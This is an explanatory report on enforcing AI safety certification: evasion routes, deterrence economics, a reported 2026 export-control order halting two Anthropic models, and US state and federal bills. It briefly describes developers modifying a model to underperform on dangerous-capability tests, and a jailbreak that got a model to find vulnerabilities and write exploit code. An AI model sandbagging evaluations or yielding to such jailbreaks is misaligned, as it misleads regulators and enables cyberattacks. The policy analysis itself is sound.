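# Enforcing AI safety certification against developers who evade it

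## What a certification rule requires, and how it can be escaped

AI safety certification is a finding, by a regulator or an outside body it approves, that an AI system or its developer meets a safety standard. Proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest current capability, and mostly apply to deployment, which means making a model available for others to use. Certification becomes binding when a law makes it a condition of release. The state must then deal with rogue actors, meaning people or companies that develop or release a system while refusing, faking or evading the required certification.

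In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, surveyed the American proposals of the time. Most would have required a licence before anyone deployed a model above some level of risk. The paper also warned that AI licensing would be unusually easy to evade.

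### Certificates, licences, audits and lawsuits

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), an essay by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), traces licensing back to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a licence to transfer crown lands. An English statute of 1552 later required alehouses to hold one. The FCC licenses those who want to broadcast and certifies products that emit radio signals. It oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and nobody may broadcast on a licensed frequency without one. The products it certifies include Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the agency's technical criteria.

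Many laws require a review before granting a licence. A US vaccine maker gets its licence only after the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed its studies, its draft labelling and sometimes its factory. But the name a statute uses doesn't reliably show whether it requires a licence. Guha and colleagues describe registration as closer to a formality that lets government know who is doing what, yet American pesticide "registration" involves a full decision on costs and benefits and so works as a licence. A more useful test is whether the law forbids release without the required document.

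An audit is an independent, documented check of whether a system meets specified requirements. It can supply the evidence for a certificate or take place long after release. Auditors report what they find, but someone else needs the power to act on it.

Liability, by contrast, makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguishes licensing from liability in this way and favours licensing because the harm from some advanced systems could be severe. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, treat liability as partly preventive too, since the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to take care. They think prevention is most valuable where harm is fast or irreversible. But it requires the regulator to predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses.

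A rule can also require a licence at different stages. Smith names three: assembling the computing cluster, training the model and deploying it. A rule that covers only deployment does nothing to stop thieves from copying a model from a badly secured data centre during training.

### Five ways out

The simplest escape is to claim that the rule does not apply. If a duty depends on how a company describes its product, the company has a strong incentive to choose the description that imposes the fewest requirements. A developer might present a new system as a small update to one that already holds a certificate, and Guha and colleagues note that regulators have not settled how large an update must be to require a new application. Sometimes the developer is right about the law, but resolving the dispute takes time either way, and the system may be in use meanwhile.

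A developer can instead accept the rule and deceive the certifier, most obviously by hiding bad results. Guha and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which the developer modifies a model so that it performs poorly on tests for dangerous capabilities but still has them, and the regulator concludes that the model is too weak to regulate. Many false statements about AI systems can be found only through a deep technical audit, which the agency may have neither the authority nor the staff to perform.

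The third way to escape a certification rule is to operate from abroad. A legislature can give a law extraterritorial reach, meaning that it binds foreign companies, but enforcing it is harder. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, ordinary enforcement needs identifiable defendants within a jurisdiction who can be compelled to pay or to serve a sentence. A foreign developer with a local subsidiary and local revenue fits that description fairly well, but one that offers only a website and a download link does not.

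Developers can also evade certification by staying anonymous. The FCC searches for unlicensed "pirate" radio stations using vehicles with direction-finding equipment, and it shut down one station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Pirate stations are easier to trace than anonymous developers because a radio signal leads back to its source, whereas a copied model file may not lead back to anyone. This is one source of the objection that licensing binds only people who obey the law.

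The last route, staying below a legal threshold, is lawful. Many AI laws apply only above a certain amount of training computation, such as 10^26 operations, so a developer who stops just short of it doesn't have to comply. Nvidia similarly designed slower chips that fell under the limit when the United States restricted exports of its most powerful ones. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator should sometimes welcome this, since the company may have given up the risky product, but that in other cases the company keeps the risk and avoids only the legal classification. Computation is a rough proxy for capability, and better training methods can produce the same capability with less of it. An enforcement agency can't fix that, so the legislature, or whoever sets the threshold, has to change it.

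### The tools of enforcement

Against the unlawful routes a state has six main tools, and each depends on having some hold over the target.

| Tool | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Takes money after a breach | Assets within reach |
| Injunction | Orders a party, through a court, to stop or to act | A defendant whom the court can punish for disobeying |
| Seizure | Takes servers, domain names or funds | Property inside the territory, or help from another state |
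| Criminal charge | Threatens individuals with prison or a criminal fine | Proof of guilt, and a person whom police can arrest |
| Withdrawal of another permit | Cancels a permission that the firm needs for other business | A firm that holds such a permit and values it |
| Pressure on intermediaries | Makes a bank, app store, web host, cloud provider or chip seller cut the actor off | A third party within reach that the actor cannot easily replace |

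The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, argue that the state should fine an offender up to their full wealth before using prison, because a fine only transfers money, while running a prison uses it up. Their argument assumes that the offender is present and has wealth to take. For foreign or anonymous actors, Curl and Rozenshtein look instead to chokepoints, which are concentrated pieces of infrastructure that a government can control even when it cannot control the user.

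### Deterrence as an inequality

Most enforcement aims to make violation unattractive, so that the agency rarely has to stop anyone by force. The standard account of when this succeeds comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break the law when doing so offers them more, on balance, than the lawful use of the same time and resources. For a company that cares only about its average return, the rule deters when

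*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the state catches and punishes the violator, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer stands to gain $100 million by releasing a model without its certificate, and the regulator catches one such violator in five. To deter the release, the penalty has to exceed $500 million, because a one-in-five chance of paying $500 million is an expected loss of $100 million. At the same odds, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $200,000, and few frontier releases are worth so little. Better detection lowers the penalty needed. If the regulator caught half of all violators, any penalty above $200 million would deter the release.

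Catching offenders takes investigators and courts, while raising the penalty in a statute costs almost nothing, so by Becker's reasoning a state can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. But Curl and Rozenshtein cite research finding that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and they suggest that spending on monitoring may do more good than raising statutory penalties. Becker knew of this pattern and took it to mean that offenders like risk. His data, however, came from felonies such as robbery and burglary. A company with a legal department may weigh a large, unlikely fine more calmly than a burglar weighs a long sentence, so the finding is only weak evidence about AI developers.

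In practice *p* is also lower than the chance of discovery, because the agency has to bring a case and win it. Polinsky and Shavell extend the formula to include the regulator's mistakes. If a quarter of detected violators persuade the regulator that they complied, the effective probability in the example drops from 20% to 15%, and the necessary penalty rises to about $667 million. Fining innocent developers by mistake also weakens deterrence, since complying then gives less protection against a fine. An agency may also decline to punish violators. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of US clinical trials in which almost 55% broke federal reporting rules. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them.

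Polinsky and Shavell instead calculate the best fine by dividing the harm by the probability of detection. If the harm is $1 billion and the chance of detection is one in five, the fine is $5 billion. A company facing that fine will go ahead only if it gains more than the harm it does, so the fine acts as a price on the conduct. A certification rule is a ban, and to enforce a ban the expected fine must exceed the violator's gain.

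Either way, someone has to be able to pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either way he loses everything he has. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because most of those losses would fall on other people.

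Suppose an AI developer has $10 million in assets and a model with a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A precaution that costs $1 million would cut the chance to 1%. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) states the usual test, which is whether a precaution costs less than the expected harm it removes. The developer should take this one, because it removes $10 million in expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 million in assets, so the precaution saves it only $100,000 in expected losses. It therefore skips the precaution, and would do so even if the damages were doubled.

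The same problem distorts the decision to release the model at all. Without the precaution, the model imposes an expected loss of $20 million on the world and $200,000 on its developer, who will therefore release it for any profit above $200,000.

Those calculations assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm however careful it was. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a developer who takes proper care owes nothing. Care then removes the whole 2% risk of ruin, which is worth $200,000 to this developer, still far less than the $1 million cost. The precaution would be worth taking if the firm had more than $50 million in assets under negligence, or more than $100 million under strict liability. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses exceptions in which parties who cannot pay for all the harm they cause are too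 careful, and argues that these never arise where a precaution only limits the size of the harm.

A low chance of being found has a similar effect to a lack of money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, treat the two together as reasons why injurers take too little care. The two effects also multiply, so if victims could trace the harm to this developer only one time in five, the precaution would be worth $20,000 to it.

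Insurance helps less than one might expect. Shavell's man with $30,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, since seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. The state can make cover compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. But if insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, compulsory cover may make those customers even less careful than before. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement may also keep parties with few assets out of an activity when they ought to be allowed to take part.

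### The case for acting in advance

Penalising the dangerous act, without waiting for the harm, can deter some of these actors. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of storing chemicals in a substandard tank. Punishing the storage takes a smaller penalty than punishing only spills, because most bad tanks never rupture. In the AI example, the developer saves $1 million by skipping the precaution. If certification requires the precaution and the regulator catches one violator in five, a fine of just over $5 million is enough to deter the developer. It has $10 million, so it can pay that fine, but the threat of $1 billion in damages would not deter it because it could not pay them.

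A fine stops deterring the developer when the gain from evasion is large enough. Suppose the same developer expects to make $100 million from an uncertified release. Even if the state could take that gain along with the original $10 million, a one-in-five chance of losing $110 million is an expected loss of only $22 million. Raising the fine wouldn't help, because the developer has nothing more to take. Prison might, since people fear it even when they have no more money to lose. Shavell lists it among the remedies but notes how much it costs society to impose.

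Regulation is not always better than liability. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that using both is generally best. But for a rogue actor with few assets or no known address, inability to pay and escape from suit far outweigh the other two factors. Fines and damages then cost the actor little or nothing, so the state has to prohibit the release in advance and be able to stop it through control of the person, the equipment or an intermediary on which the release depends.

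## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department stopped the deployment of two Anthropic frontier models. No federal statute required a safety certificate for them. The department relied on export control law, which governs what companies may send abroad. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers worldwide.

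### From a voluntary framework to a worldwide shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners.

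Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Under section 3(c) of the final order, though, nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Section 5(a) preserved every power that agencies already held under other laws, so section 3(c) didn't stop Commerce from using its export powers.

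Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security.

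Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign staff in Anthropic's American offices.

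Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to both models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

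After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The requirement still applied to Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

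On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

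### The security case

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and used export controls only after the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

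The fear is easier to understand because the two models had much the same abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone had completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards, anyone who learned the method could have used Fable 5 to do much the same.

Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique fell far short of this. It tested other models on the same material and reported that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back online, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

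The Commerce Department offered less evidence that others could check. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

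The fix was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. So the order produced a safety improvement, though a small one if Anthropic is right about the flaw.

### The legal basis

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually names controlled items on a public list. It can also use a private "is-informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

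Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about selling certain chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used the letters fairly regularly for chip exports, usually for sales to specific counterparties.

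Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statutory text, which LegalFix reproduces, gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of such a control, and that describes the June letter well.

The difficulty is in an earlier step, because the power covers technology that the government has identified under subsection (a). That subsection, in GovInfo's text of the US Code, calls for a regular process in which the Defense, Energy and State departments take part alongside Commerce. The section also provides for public comment. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip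 it. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Kessler testified to the committee in July that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. That may be right about how Commerce sends a letter, but it doesn't settle whether anyone had first identified the models as an emerging technology in the way the statute describes.

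The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain it. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. But the letter restricted a Canadian programmer as tightly as a Chinese intelligence officer, and Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

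### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions need a controlled item and an export of it. Commerce broke new ground on each.

The order treated the model itself as the controlled item. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, as a blueprint is for a machine. A model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run it, fit that definition fairly well. A Biden administration rule put certain weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any other controlled item for which the models were required.

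A control on model weights alone would have barely affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights. But Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that such a control would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

The claim that remote access is an export is harder to defend. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, they receive an answer, but the model stays where it is. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. But there has to be a release, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a prompt is one. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the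 underlying technology. A Fable user does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

BIS had applied similar reasoning to cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use of the software as outside export control as long as the supplier transferred no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown noted in late June that they were still on the agency's website.

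Congress seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The House would have had little reason to pass it if it thought BIS already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

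Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own system on the answers. The rival can obtain part of the technology this way, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct human-readable source code from it.

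Rozenshtein also considers the theory that an individual answer counts as technology if it contains information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. This theory avoids the question of what counts as a release, because Anthropic clearly releases its answers to users. It would support a control on dangerous answers, but to cut off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

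### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, The Next Web reported. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

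A week later Commerce lifted the controls and Legion dropped the suit, so the case settled neither of Commerce's new claims. An agency can use a legally doubtful power repeatedly if it withdraws each order before a judge rules on it. One of Legion's lawyers, discussing the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

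### Licensing without a statute

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block a model, provided that a statute set out a fair and open procedure "grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government stop the deployment of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

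The order's influence went beyond Anthropic. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it introduced the model as a limited preview for a small group of partners, having told the government who was taking part. OpenAI said that officials had requested this, and Altman called it "bad news". Reports that the administration had approved a broad launch appeared on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

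The framework is voluntary, and a developer that ignores it breaks no rule, so it is not a licence in the ordinary sense. But Kessler told the House committee that developers who don't follow the path in the June order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. That remark is the best evidence for the claim that the framework is *de facto* licensing, because it links a voluntary scheme to compulsory restrictions. OpenAI's twelve-day wait is weaker evidence, because the company might have agreed to it even without Anthropic's example.

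People who disagree about AI regulation made similar complaints about this order. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, asked whether the government now had a kill switch to use on American laboratories whenever a vulnerability surfaced. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

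Commerce had some justification for its approach. Congress had given it no specific emergency power over AI models, and if officials believed that a working cyber weapon was on public sale, months of rulemaking would have been little use. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The better criticism is that other developers could learn almost nothing from the order. Under a certification rule, a company knows in advance what it has to show. Here, the four House members had to ask what criteria would get Fable 5 restored and whether Commerce had measured comparable models against the same standard. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create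 a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review, and mentions the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt.

### Other federal powers over models

Another possible legal basis for the order was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate dealings with foreign nationals during a declared emergency. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. According to the Harvard essay, the Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and this legal basis is even weaker than the one Commerce used.

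The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the government broad powers to collect information from industry. The Biden administration used them to make developers report the results of safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI, writing while the Act's 2019 renewal was in force, also considered the government's power under the Act to allocate scarce goods. In theory, officials could have reserved AI chips for companies that met licensing conditions. But no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War ended, and the institute thought such an aggressive use unlikely.

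The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. A series of such settlements might come to resemble a licensing regime, but the commission has mostly confined itself to consumer protection.

The government can also put pressure on developers by writing safety conditions into federal contracts, though a developer can escape those conditions by giving up the business. Earlier in 2026, the administration tried much harsher measures against Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for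 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record behind those measures as "slim".

The judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic illegal and baseless, but a narrower case about a related Pentagon rule was still pending in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The dispute is one reason some observers suspected a grudge behind the export letter. It also shows that Anthropic was willing to sue the government, which makes its quick compliance in June more striking.

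### Why the order worked

The order was unusually easy to enforce against Anthropic. The company is American and has known executives. In June its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a great deal to lose. The threatened penalties were therefore credible. Commerce would also have noticed a violation almost at once, because anyone abroad could have checked whether Fable 5 still answered. In Becker's terms, the probability of detection was close to one.

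Anthropic also offered the models as a service. Users sent prompts to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so Anthropic could end access within hours without their cooperation. If it had refused, Commerce could probably have written to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud platforms also offered Fable 5.

None of this would have helped much if Anthropic had published the weights, because the government could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded. The government's legal position would also have been weaker, since the export regulations generally exempt software that its maker has published without restricting further sharing.

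Anthropic was also cooperative. Before launching Fable 5, it let the US government and the British institute test the model's safeguards. It then obeyed an order that it considered mistaken and that a court might well have struck down. The episode is strong evidence that the United States can halt a hosted model in an emergency, but it provides very little evidence of whether the government could stop a developer who hides, moves abroad or refuses to comply.

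The order succeeded, but the disputed ability remained available. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick's letter did not cover, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The shutdown may also have made future shutdowns less effective, because some European lawmakers took it as a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. If European customers move to other suppliers, a future letter to an American company will affect fewer of them.

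## US state laws and the bills before Congress

The Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 because no federal statute gave it emergency power over AI models. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents. One bill before Congress would ban developers from deploying models unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and two would let a cabinet secretary order a company to shut down a model.

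### Disclosure laws in three states

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the three state laws and describes their thresholds as materially identical. Each law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

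California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

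Under SB 53, the developer sets the risk thresholds in its own framework. If it releases a model in breach of that framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, but the law gives nobody the power to stop the release. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a company that trains a frontier model and earns $400 million a year must publish a transparency report but faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

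New York weakened its law in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to change it. The changes cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

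Under New York's law, no large frontier developer may operate in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*. This requirement resembles a licence, but the company only has to file the statement, and no official judges the model. Operating without one costs $1,000 a day.

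Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, so a company with a weak framework could still get a good report. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because accountants often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack auditing experience.

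| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

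The law firms' accounts of the New York and Illinois laws mention no power to halt a release either. Both laws expressly bar private citizens from suing under them, according to Wilson Sonsini.

### A federal ban on untested systems

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest to a licensing rule. Every developer of an advanced AI system would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying such a system without meeting these obligations, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

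The bill would require developers to take part in testing. The department would test each system, partly by trying to jailbreak it as a skilled attacker would, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill does not let the department forbid deployment because of bad results, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did very badly.

The bill is partly meant to help work out what permanent rules should look like. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan that includes recommended certification procedures and licensing requirements. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

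The rule would still be useful against rogue actors because violations are easy to prove. Officials would only need to show that a developer had deployed a model without taking part, not that the model was dangerous.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

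| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, across 36 months | A published framework, a yearly audit and registration |
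| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, across 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Breaking most of these duties would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. Each very large developer would hire an IVO, which would report at least every six months and also examine models that the developer used only internally.

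An independent verification organization (IVO) has a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it has to judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the same model.

If the IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must pass the opinion to the Under Secretary. But the FRONTIER Act wouldn't block a release or fine a developer because of an unfavourable opinion, so it would create a form of certification without making it a condition of deployment.

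An IVO's finding can lead to a shutdown only if it identifies an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who may act but has no duty to.

Since the developer hires the IVO, the IVO has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by revoking an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence but would not have to pay the victims. This bill does not give developers the same protection, though some safe-harbour bills would.

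### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover frontier developers of every size.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect when officials served it on the developer and last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. However, the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department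 would be ruling on a challenge to its own order.

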